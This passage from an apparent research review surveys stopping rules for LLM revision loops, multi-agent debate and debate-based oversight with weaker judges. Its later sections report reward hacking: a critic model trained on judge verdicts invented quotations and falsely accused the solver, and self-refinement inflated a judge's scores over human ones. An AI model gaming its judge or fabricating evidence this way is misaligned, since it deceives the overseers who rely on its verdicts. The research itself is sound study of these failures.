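The problem is much easier when an outside check supplies the score. Hammar and colleagues ran three models on 50 programming tasks for up to ten rounds. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed scored higher the less time and memory it used. The loop kept the best program so far and stopped when that program's score reached a threshold the researchers had calculated from 50 other tasks.

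They measured each rule by the value of the final score minus the cost of the model calls. The threshold beat every cap from one to six rounds for all three models and all four values they placed on quality. The best cap depended on that value. At the lowest value, a perfect program was worth one cent, and a single round with Claude Haiku 4.5 also cost one cent, so no revision with that model could be worth more than it cost.

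The threshold also beat a rule from *Stop When Enough* (2025) that adjusts its thresholds as it runs. The paper's method ends a chain of reasoning once the model's self-correction becomes repetitive.

Hammar and colleagues also prove that the best threshold is the same in every round. The proof assumes that better programs lead to better revisions on average, and that the expected gain shrinks as quality rises. The result extends Weitzman's constant cutoff to drafts that depend on earlier ones. But their experiment defines quality by the test suite, and its costs don't include running the tests.

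### A published gain that no usable rule could reach

In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) studied a loop that finds objects in images. Given a phrase such as "the zebra looking left", a model draws a box around the object. It then receives the image with its box drawn on it and revises the box twice. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

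The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on examples of corrections, then trained a second version further with reinforcement learning. They recorded all three boxes for each of 505 test images and applied several stopping rules to them. The table gives the share of correct boxes.

| Rule | Fine-tuned model | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First box, no revision | 0.796 | 0.794 |
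| Last box | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Stop when successive boxes overlap by 90% | 0.644 | 0.756 |
| Stop when the box moves less than 5% | 0.685 | 0.756 |
| Box the model is most confident in | 0.723 | 0.762 |
| Oracle choice of box | 0.820 | 0.820 |

The original model, without extra training or revision, also scored 0.796. The oracle result therefore looks like a gain of 2.4 percentage points, or about 12 images. An earlier version of the paper reported only the oracle result and concluded that revision helped. The current version uses the same recorded boxes but concludes that the best policy is not to revise.

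The oracle can always choose the first box, so it never scores lower than that box. Variation between the boxes can only raise its score, even if most revisions do harm. Two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's first boxes were already accurate, and revision made 63% of those worse. Most of the oracle's gain came from the worst fifth of the boxes, where it raised the average overlap only from 0.10 to 0.20, below the 0.50 a box needs to count as correct.

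Both convergence tests compare at least two boxes, so they always require one revision, whatever the threshold. On this task, that revision usually made the result worse.

The model also made little use of the feedback. When Tripathy and Krishnan secretly replaced the fine-tuned model's box on the image with the true one, the average overlap of the model's next box rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. When they used a wrong box instead, the overlap fell to 0.55. A perfect stopping rule could therefore have limited the damage but not made the revisions much better.

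Oracle selection can also hide harm. When the researchers ran the loop on the original model without training it to revise, the oracle score was 48.7%, but the last box was correct only 17.0% of the time. They blame iteration for the whole fall from 79.6% to 17.0%, but about half of it or more happened before any revision. The oracle could have chosen the first box every time, so the first boxes were correct at most 48.7% of the time. The change in the prompt is a likely cause of this earlier fall.

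Tripathy and Krishnan propose that papers on revision report accuracy without revision, under the best usable stopping rule, and under the oracle. Researchers should fix the list of usable rules in advance, since choosing the best of many rules on the test data would introduce another oracle. They report that, by this standard, revision lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 11.1 points. Including the confidence rule from their own table would have reduced the loss to 7.3 points, which still favours the first box.

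### Letting the existing draft win

A loop can protect a good draft by accepting a revision only if it appears better. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with always accepting the revision. Two Qwen3 models made 16 attempts at each problem in six mathematics benchmarks. To correct an attempt, the system kept its opening steps, added a new user message asking for a concise solution, and had the model continue from there. A small trained classifier, called the gate, estimated whether each attempt was correct.

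Gated replacement accepted a new attempt only if it raised the gate's score, and correction stopped once the answer repeated. Unconditional replacement accepted every new attempt and ran for three rounds.

Most of the improvement under both rules came in round 1, when gated replacement was ahead on both models. Gated replacement gained nothing more in later rounds and sometimes lost a little. Under unconditional replacement, the smaller model's results kept improving through round 3, while the larger model's peaked in round 2 and then declined slightly but stayed above their round 1 level.

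The gated loop differs from unconditional replacement in its acceptance rule, and it also has a convergence test. If an attempt reaches the same wrong answer twice, the gated loop stops correcting it, while unconditional replacement tries again. This may explain why the gated loop stopped improving, but Jeon and colleagues did not test the acceptance rule and the stopping rule separately.

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) makes keeping the existing draft one of three options in every round. A critic lists problems with the existing draft, and an author writes a revision. A third agent combines the strongest parts of the existing draft and the revision. Three judges then rank the existing draft, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which. A draft gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and the existing draft wins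 ties. The loop stops when the existing draft wins two rounds in a row.

To choose that number, they applied different requirements to 17 recorded runs.

| Consecutive wins required | Runs that stopped | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.1 |

After a single win, the existing draft later lost to a challenger in 94% of the runs. Requiring a third win doubled the cost and left four runs unfinished. One run reached two straight wins in round 15 and continued for 11 more rounds. Six of seven judges preferred its draft from round 15 to the one from round 25. However, the figures in the table are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the 17 runs include five repeats of one task, and the paper reports elsewhere that one of those repeats never stopped.

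On five writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, Autoreason's final drafts averaged 27.8 points out of 35 from a panel of model judges. A simpler loop of 15 rounds of criticism and revision averaged 22.4. Autoreason makes about six model calls a round, so SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also ran the simpler loop for 90 rounds on one task to match the number of calls. Its draft from round 90 scored 11 out of 21, compared with 15 for Autoreason. But its draft from round 15 scored 16, so on that task, stopping the simpler loop early worked about as well as running Autoreason.

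How soon the loop stops depends on how strong the challengers are. When SHL0MS and Hermes Agent removed the combined version, the existing draft won the first two rounds and the loop stopped. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an open-ended design task, the existing draft won only six of 50 rounds, the loop never stopped, and the final draft came last among five methods. Requiring a challenger to win by at least two points made the loop stop after 15 rounds, but the final draft still scored only 23 out of 49, compared with 43 for criticism and revision.

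Autoreason did better with Sonnet 4.6 when the task had a 500-word limit and a fixed set of facts: it stopped after ten rounds and came first. This result may not be reliable, because all five runs on another task with similar limits reached the 25-round cap.

Autoreason gained the most when Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker writer, produced the drafts. It received a perfect score of 42 on all three tasks, while the first draft averaged 33.7 and criticism and revision averaged 16.3. But Sonnet 4 judged both the rounds and the final comparison, so the loop had selected drafts by the preferences of the model that graded them. In another comparison, scored out of 28, Autoreason led the first draft by 4.7 points when Sonnet judged the rounds and by 2.4 when Haiku did, so about half of its lead depended on the stronger judge.

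The paper also reports gains on programming problems scored with hidden tests. Those experiments used a structured analysis of failures instead of the three-way choice, so they don't test this stopping rule.

### Choosing a draft after the loop has finished

Another option is to let the loop finish and then choose among all the versions it produced. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (MGH CLAI, 2026) describes a test of this at Massachusetts General Hospital, using a system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical data. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detected, swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next, most severely for rare symptoms. For brain fog after COVID, which affected 3% of patients, one version was 95% accurate but detected no cases. Answering "no" for every patient would have been 97% accurate, so a stopping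 rule based on accuracy could have accepted a useless version.

The group first added an agent that watched the process and corrected its course, but it overcorrected and the swings grew larger. They then replaced it with an agent that waited until the end and selected the best round. This prevented the collapse, and the selected version outperformed expert-compiled word lists by 331% for brain fog and 7% for chest pain. These gains are relative, and the larger one may partly reflect a weak starting point.

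Choosing the best version afterwards was practical here because the system wrote instructions for repeated use. The group could score each version on a development set with known answers and then apply the best one to new patients. A loop that writes a single summary has no such set, so it has to judge the drafts directly.

A trained judge can sometimes choose well among many attempts. Jeon and colleagues used their gate to choose one of 32 independent attempts at each mathematics problem. Averaged over four models, a single attempt was right 37.1% of the time, and at least one of the 32 was right for 53.5% of the problems. The gate's choice was right for 52.0%, which is nearly all of the possible gain. Part of that gain came from discarding attempts that ran out of space before giving an answer.

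The gate did less well when selecting from a mixture of original and corrected attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was right for 71.3% of the problems, but the gate selected a right one for only 63.0%, so it missed some of the right answers that correction produced.

### Confidence thresholds for repeated sampling

Confidence thresholds became common in self-consistency, a method that samples repeatedly and takes a majority vote. Adaptive self-consistency, introduced in 2023, stops sampling when the leading answer is likely enough to remain the most common one. Early-stopping self-consistency, introduced in 2024, draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree.

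The adaptive rule can be worked out by hand for two competing answers. Before sampling, it treats every possible split between them as equally likely. After *n* identical answers and no others, the probability that the leading answer is the more common one is

1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.938 after three matching answers and 0.969 after four, so with a threshold of 0.95, sampling stops at four. If one answer disagrees, the most common answer needs six votes.

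As with the certificates from CITE, this probability concerns only the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

Later methods also use the model's confidence in each answer. *CoRefine* (2026) describes CISC, a 2025 method that gives more weight to confident votes and needs 40% less sampling for the same accuracy. *TASR* (2026) applies a confidence threshold to a loop that reads one more passage in each round, up to five. The loop stops early only when the answer repeats and the model favors the answer's first word strongly enough over the alternatives. The method calibrates this measure beforehand on questions with known answers.

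Calibration of this kind adjusts the confidence values but keeps their order, so it can't help if right and wrong answers receive similar values. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Tripathy and Krishnan's models had both problems. On average, they gave their boxes a probability of about 0.40 of being correct, although most of the boxes were correct, and the correlation between confidence and actual overlap was only about 0.22. Stopping at the first box with a confidence of at least 0.5 gave the fine-tuned model an accuracy of 69.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowered accuracy to 66.7%, because the loop rejected and revised more good boxes. Underconfidence mainly wastes samples in repeated sampling, but in a revision loop it can also damage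 correct work.

The threshold matters less when another attempt rarely does harm. Jeon and colleagues varied the gate score below which an attempt received a correction. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of attempts corrected from 64% to 100%, but changed average accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With results like these, a developer can choose the threshold almost entirely based on cost.

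## Experiments on debate and agreement

The two kinds of debate described earlier end in different ways. Models that exchange and revise answers without a judge usually stop when they agree. When opponents argue before a less capable judge, as a form of oversight, the developer has to decide how many turns the judge should hear.

### Debates that end in agreement

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for debates without a judge. Most of the experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds to limit expense, but the researchers reported further gains from more rounds. On arithmetic with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and the debate 81.8%. On school mathematics, the debate scored 85.0% and the vote 81.0%, a gap about the size of the margin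 of error.

The copies almost always ended up agreeing. Du and colleagues called the models "agreeable" and found that debates ran longer and reached better answers when they described the other answers as "additional advice" in the prompt than when they asked the models to update their answers based on the others' opinions. How quickly the models agree therefore depends partly on how readily they defer to each other, so quick agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

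Morandi notes that later debate methods also fixed the number of rounds. Researchers who varied the number mostly found that the gains ended early. Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, had pairs of models infer product attributes, such as shape, from pictures and titles. Scores rose in the first one or two rounds of debate, then fell or fluctuated, and the models often converged on wrong answers. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one to five rounds between two models and reached its highest accuracy, 79.7%, with one round. In longer debates, one of the models tended to get stuck in unproductive exchanges.

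In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), three agents discussed yes-or-no questions for one to ten rounds before voting. The questions came from the StrategyQA dataset and needed several steps of reasoning. Accuracy fell as the number of rounds rose. In a pilot study for *When Order Matters* (2026), by contrast, accuracy and unanimity on 50 graduate-level science questions both rose until about round 4 and then levelled off.

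The exact definition of agreement seems to matter little. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compared majority agreement, unanimity and stance entropy, which measures how divided the agents' positions are. The table shows its results for five agents drawn from three small models, with accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD | Tokens per CUAD question |
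|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no debate | 90.8 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 670 |
| Majority | 90.8 | 83.2 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 2,769 |
| Unanimity | 91.4 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 2,934 |
| Stance entropy | 91.0 | 83.2 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 2,934 |

The three rules differ by less than one point on every benchmark. On CUAD, a benchmark of legal contracts, a single agent beat all three with about a quarter of the text.

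### How often unanimous models are wrong

A loop that stops when all its models agree will stop even if they agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a wrong consensus occurs. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated for four rounds on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge with ten options per question. From the second round on, each model read a summary of all the answers and reasons from the previous round.

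The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the last round, they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of those questions (23.9%). This share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. Across all questions, 586 debates ended in a wrong consensus and 3,434 in a right one, so about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong.

Agreement was much more reliable when the models agreed from the start. Of the 2,195 questions without an initial dispute, only 117 (5.3%) ended in a wrong consensus. This is probably for the same reason that late acceptances are unreliable in other loops. Models disagree more often on hard questions, and those questions are still hard after the models agree. Sending every initially disputed question to a person would catch 80% of the wrong consensuses, but it would also send on roughly 40% of the right ones.

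### Acting only when one answer remains

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that uses the models' stated probabilities instead of their votes. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option, and the system averages each option's probabilities across the models, a method called linear pooling. If three models give option B probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its pooled probability is 0.6.

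The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to set how low an option's pooled probability must be to rule it out. This cutoff is based on calibration questions, which have known answers. The system runs the debate on each calibration question and computes a score, which is 1 minus the pooled probability of the right answer. It then sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and, for a permitted error rate of α, uses the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold.

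Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and α is 10%. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.70, an option remains possible when its pooled probability is at least 0.30.

| Pooled probabilities of the options | Options that remain | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.80, B 0.15, C 0.05 | A | Acts on A |
| A 0.55, B 0.35, C 0.10 | A and B | Sends A and B to a person |
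| A 0.28, B 0.26, C 0.24, D 0.22 | None | Asks for a full review |

If a new question is drawn from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 18/20 chance of falling at or below the threshold, so the remaining options include the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the models' probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the threshold adjusts to them.

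The adjustment can be large. With α at 5%, an option in mathematics needed a pooled probability of 26% to stay in the set in the last round, and the average set held 1.01 options. In law, the cutoff was 0.3%, and the average set held 6.9 of the ten options. The law cutoff had fallen from 2% in the first round, which means that the right answer to the hardest law questions received less probability as the debate went on.

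The next table shows how often more than one option remained after the last round, which would have sent the question to a person.

| Subject | Initial disputes that ended in wrong consensus | Wrong consensuses flagged | Right consensuses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Economics | 25.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
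| Law | 34.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 23.9% | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the rule flagged 480 of the 586 wrong consensuses, along with about 1,095 right ones. Its performance varied widely by subject. In law, it flagged almost everything, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it caught only four of 35 wrong consensuses. It worked best in physics, where it caught most of the errors and sent few right answers for review.

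Simpler rules did about as well. Flagging every question whose top pooled probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong consensuses, along with 26.8% of the right ones. Compared with the conformal rule, that would miss about 15 more errors but avoid about 175 unnecessary reviews. A threshold on entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the options, caught 80.0% of the wrong consensuses and 35.1% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their method's advantages are its guarantee and the short list of options it gives the reviewer.

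The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the answers the system acts on. Suppose the system narrows ten of 100 questions to a single option and acts on it, and five of those options are wrong. If the sets for the other 90 questions all contain the right answer, coverage is 95%, as promised, but half of the automated answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so it can fail for a particular kind of question, and it no longer holds if new questions differ from the calibration questions.

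The coverage guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that stops as soon as one option remains has the optional-stopping problem described earlier, and Wang and colleagues claim no coverage for it. In their law tests, this rule settled only about 30 of 551 questions before the last round, and 90.0% of those answers were right, compared with 67.9% for stopping at consensus. The researchers attribute the difference to selection, not better reasoning. In mathematics, the two rules were about equally accurate.

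Answers that settled later were again less reliable. In physics, with α at 10%, 92.2% of the answers that settled in the first round were right. That share fell to 81.0% in the second round and about 54% in the third, though only about 13 questions settled that late.

*SMADE-IE* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence instead of agreement to decide when a debate should end. Its agents argue over how to label a name in a text, such as whether "Apple" refers to an organisation or a product. A separate model scores how well the text supports each argument, and the system keeps a running estimate of confidence in each label. The debate stops when the estimates settle or one label is clearly ahead. On two benchmarks, the method used 80% to 85% fewer tokens than an earlier multi-agent system. However, it also handles simple sentences without debate, so the stopping rule accounts for only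 part of the saving.

### Stopping when a panel's accuracy settles

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for stability across a whole batch of questions. Seven copies of a model evaluated answers and debated their verdicts for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a probability distribution to the counts.

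The researchers use a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions, each of which lets a judge's chance of being right vary between questions, whereas a binomial distribution would assume the same chance on every question. The mixture allows for two groups, such as questions that most of the panel gets right and questions that most of it gets wrong. The method then compares the new fit with the previous round's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if the estimated share of questions on which a judge is more likely to be wrong than right falls from 40% to 37%, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops once the statistic has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

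This rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy compared with the full ten. But that comparison leaves out a majority vote without debate, which needs less computation. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. For Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks, the vote scored 81.8%, ten rounds of debate scored 74.0% and debate stopped early scored 73.7%.

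The method counts correct verdicts, so it needs the right answers and is a form of oracle stopping. It also finds one stopping round for the whole batch instead of one for each question. A developer could still run it on a labelled sample to choose a maximum number of rounds for later work.

The distribution can be stable even when some panels are wrong. On JudgeBench, a test for model judges, the panels had moved towards two extremes by round 2: all seven judges right or all seven wrong. After that, the distribution barely changed because few panels of either kind changed their answers.

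### A moderator that learns when to stop

A developer can also train a model to decide when a debate should end. In *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), two debaters exchanged answers for up to five rounds. In each round, a moderator read the question and the debaters' latest responses, then either let the debate continue or stopped it and gave a final answer.

The researchers trained the moderator by reinforcement learning on debates about 1,000 questions with known answers. It earned rewards for using the correct output format, for giving a correct final answer, and for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer and continuing when neither did. In use, it has to judge from the debaters' responses whether either is right.

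The researchers replaced one part of the trained moderator at a time to separate the effect of when to stop from the effect of which answer to choose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when all the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What ends the debate | What picks the answer | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate, no trained moderator | Majority vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
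| Trained moderator | Majority vote | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Cap of three rounds | Trained moderator | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained moderator | Trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

Learned stopping made almost no difference when the debaters voted on the answer, possibly because a vote between two debaters can't settle a disagreement. But when the trained moderator also picked the answer, forcing it to answer after exactly three rounds lowered the score by two to ten points. The moderator seems to choose best when it would have stopped anyway.

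The main improvement came from choosing better among the answers the debaters had already given. On MMLU, at least one debater gave the right answer to 385 of 500 questions before the untrained moderator stopped the debate, but the moderator's final answer was wrong on 77 of them. The trained moderator usually stopped sooner, when a right answer had appeared on only 351 questions, but its final answer was wrong on only 15 of those. Its better selection more than made up for the right answers lost by stopping earlier.

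The advantage of moderated debate over a single model varies by benchmark. One copy of Llama reasoning step by step scored 83.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the debate, but 62.6% on MMLU, nearly five points below it. The main experiments used only small models. AMC, a set of competition problems, has 83 questions, so one question changes the score by 1.2 points.

### How many turns a judge needs to hear

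The complexity results described earlier suggest that extra turns allow a limited judge to settle harder questions, but early experiments with people did not show this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved people's accuracy on questions about long texts.

Access to information mattered more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which debate helped judges when only the debaters could see the source text. The advantage shrank when the judges could see it too. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

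Elasky and colleagues directly tested whether extra turns help, using judges who could see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the full version, both sides made an opening statement and a rebuttal. In the short version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening.

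The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For three of five pairs of debater and judge, the score was 7 to 16 points higher when the judge heard a full debate than when it heard only the proposer. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. For those three pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

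Whether debate helped depended more on the critic's ability than on the number of turns. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. For the other two pairs, neither the short nor the full debate helped. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a single independent critique when the aim is one verdict on one answer. They don't extend this advice to training, where more turns may be useful even if they don't change the verdict.

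Kenton and colleagues found a case in training where an additional turn helped. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, using a weaker judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge read a solution and a critique, and in one version it also read the solver's rebuttal. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the critique helped verdicts stay accurate for longer during training, and the rebuttal helped further. Solving accuracy was nearly the same with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. An extra turn may therefore be worth adding mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

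Both experiments used short debates, and the judges ruled on the solution as a whole. Neither tested the long debates that the theory describes, in which opponents narrow a dispute until only one checkable step remains. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flawed step may still have to work out the final answer, because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct result.

### Whether longer debates inform judges or persuade them

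The same training runs provide evidence that longer arguments can persuade a judge without informing it. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and even then the critic used bold text and emphatic language. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

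The rebuttals were also poorly argued. The solver replied in capital letters and made its own accusations against the critic. But when the judge saw the rebuttal, it went back to examining the mathematics, and its verdicts improved. The extra turn seems to have helped by countering a misleading critique, whereas longer turns gave the critic more room to mislead.

Experiments with human judges also suggest that hearing opposing arguments matters more than the amount of argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. After a debate with three turns of up to 100 words per side, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After three turns with a single adviser who argued for one statement, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%,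 which was not a significant change. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the judges were far from reliable even after the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. Neither result shows how many turns are best.

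Model judges benefited less consistently. In one setting tested by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A critic can also make a judge less careful. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them.

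More discussion among the judges can also spread errors. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar model judges deliberate, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer were more confident. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Using different models may therefore do more than extra discussion to keep a panel from agreeing on a wrong answer.

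*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the two kinds of debate. Two advisers work through their disagreement step by step, and a judge then checks the consensus they reach. For one pair of advisers, this method raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with adversarial debate, but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find a resolved argument easier to follow, while stronger judges can learn from the conflict. However, if the advisers agree on a wrong answer, neither will point out the mistake to the judge.

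## Experiments on gaming the stopping rule

A loop can approve bad work even when no model is trying to cheat. Keeping the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the judge has overrated. The gap between score and quality can widen much further when a writer revises to suit the judge, when developers train a model on the judge's scores, or when agents have access to the tests.

### Why high scores exaggerate quality

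Suppose a judge's score *S* is the sum of a draft's true quality *Q* and an error *E*. Quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of 0 and the same variance. If one unit is the standard deviation of quality, the standard deviation of the score is √2. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten drafts has an expected score of 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is quality:

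E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s*/2

The expected quality of the chosen draft is therefore only 1.09. Choosing by score still helps, because a random draft would have an expected quality of 0. A held-out final check can correct the estimate. If a second judge with independent errors scores only the chosen draft, its score will average 1.09. But if the loop tries again whenever the second judge gives a low score, that judge becomes part of the selection and its accepted scores are inflated too.

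A score threshold causes the same bias, because it selects high scores one draft at a time. A loop that stops at the first score of 2 or more takes about 13 drafts on average. The accepted draft has an expected score of 2.64 but an expected true quality of 1.32, and only about 18% of accepted drafts have a true quality of 2 or more. With a pass-or-fail check, the same bias appears as false accepts that build up over repeated checks.

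When errors are normally distributed, a higher threshold still selects better drafts. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent of quality, whether this holds depends on how common very large errors are. If errors are light-tailed (large ones quickly become rare) and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed, and extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, expected quality falls back to that of an average draft as the threshold rises.

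A rare fault in the judge has a similar effect. Suppose the judge normally measures quality exactly, but one draft in 1,000, whatever its quality, triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score.

| Threshold | Share of accepted drafts with the fault | Average quality of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 4, excellent drafts are so much rarer than faults that the loop accepts almost nothing else.

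Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. When they added an artificial heavy-tailed error that rewarded the word "the", training produced text that was full of that word and earned a reward above one billion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds less danger in choosing the highest-scoring of a limited number of drafts. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the highest score grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of drafts. This limits how extreme the score can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen draft is good.

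### When more drafts lower quality

If a judge is least reliable about the drafts it rates most highly, generating more drafts and picking its favorite eventually lowers quality. Let *u* be a draft's percentile on the judge's scale, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is *u* − 0.8*u*²⁰. Quality then rises with the score up to about the 86th percentile and falls steeply near the top. The highest-scoring of *n* drafts has an average quality of *n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.8*n*/(*n* + 20).

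| Drafts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile of the chosen draft | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average quality of the chosen draft | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The score rises throughout, but quality peaks at five drafts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this peak the hacking threshold and derive a way to find it. They argue that average quality has at most one turning point as the number of drafts grows, so a developer can look for the point where one more draft no longer raises it. Their theorem needs the extra condition that quality itself turns at most once as the score rises. For example, if quality were *u* − *u*¹⁰ + 0.2*u*¹⁰⁰, average quality would rise, fall and then rise again.

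The method requires true quality scores for a sample of drafts. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the score misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. With about 50 or more drafts, picking at random but favouring high scores gave about 10% higher true quality than always picking the top score. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences with 25% label noise and again found runs in which quality rose and then fell. Where the score was misleading throughout, the best policy was to ignore it when selecting drafts.

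These experiments generated drafts independently and used a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. In a review loop, the judge's comments also shape each new draft, so true quality may peak sooner. Capping the number of rounds can protect quality as well as save money, but only if the developer has measured quality without relying on the judge.

### Essays written for their own judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) were the first to show directly, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, that a judge's scores can diverge from human scores during self-revision. They started with 23 human-written college application essays and used one model as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on criteria such as grammar, depth, detail and style, then gave an overall score and written feedback, which the author used to rewrite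 the essay. Three human annotators scored every version against the same criteria, and none saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the annotators' scores for them improved in the later rounds.

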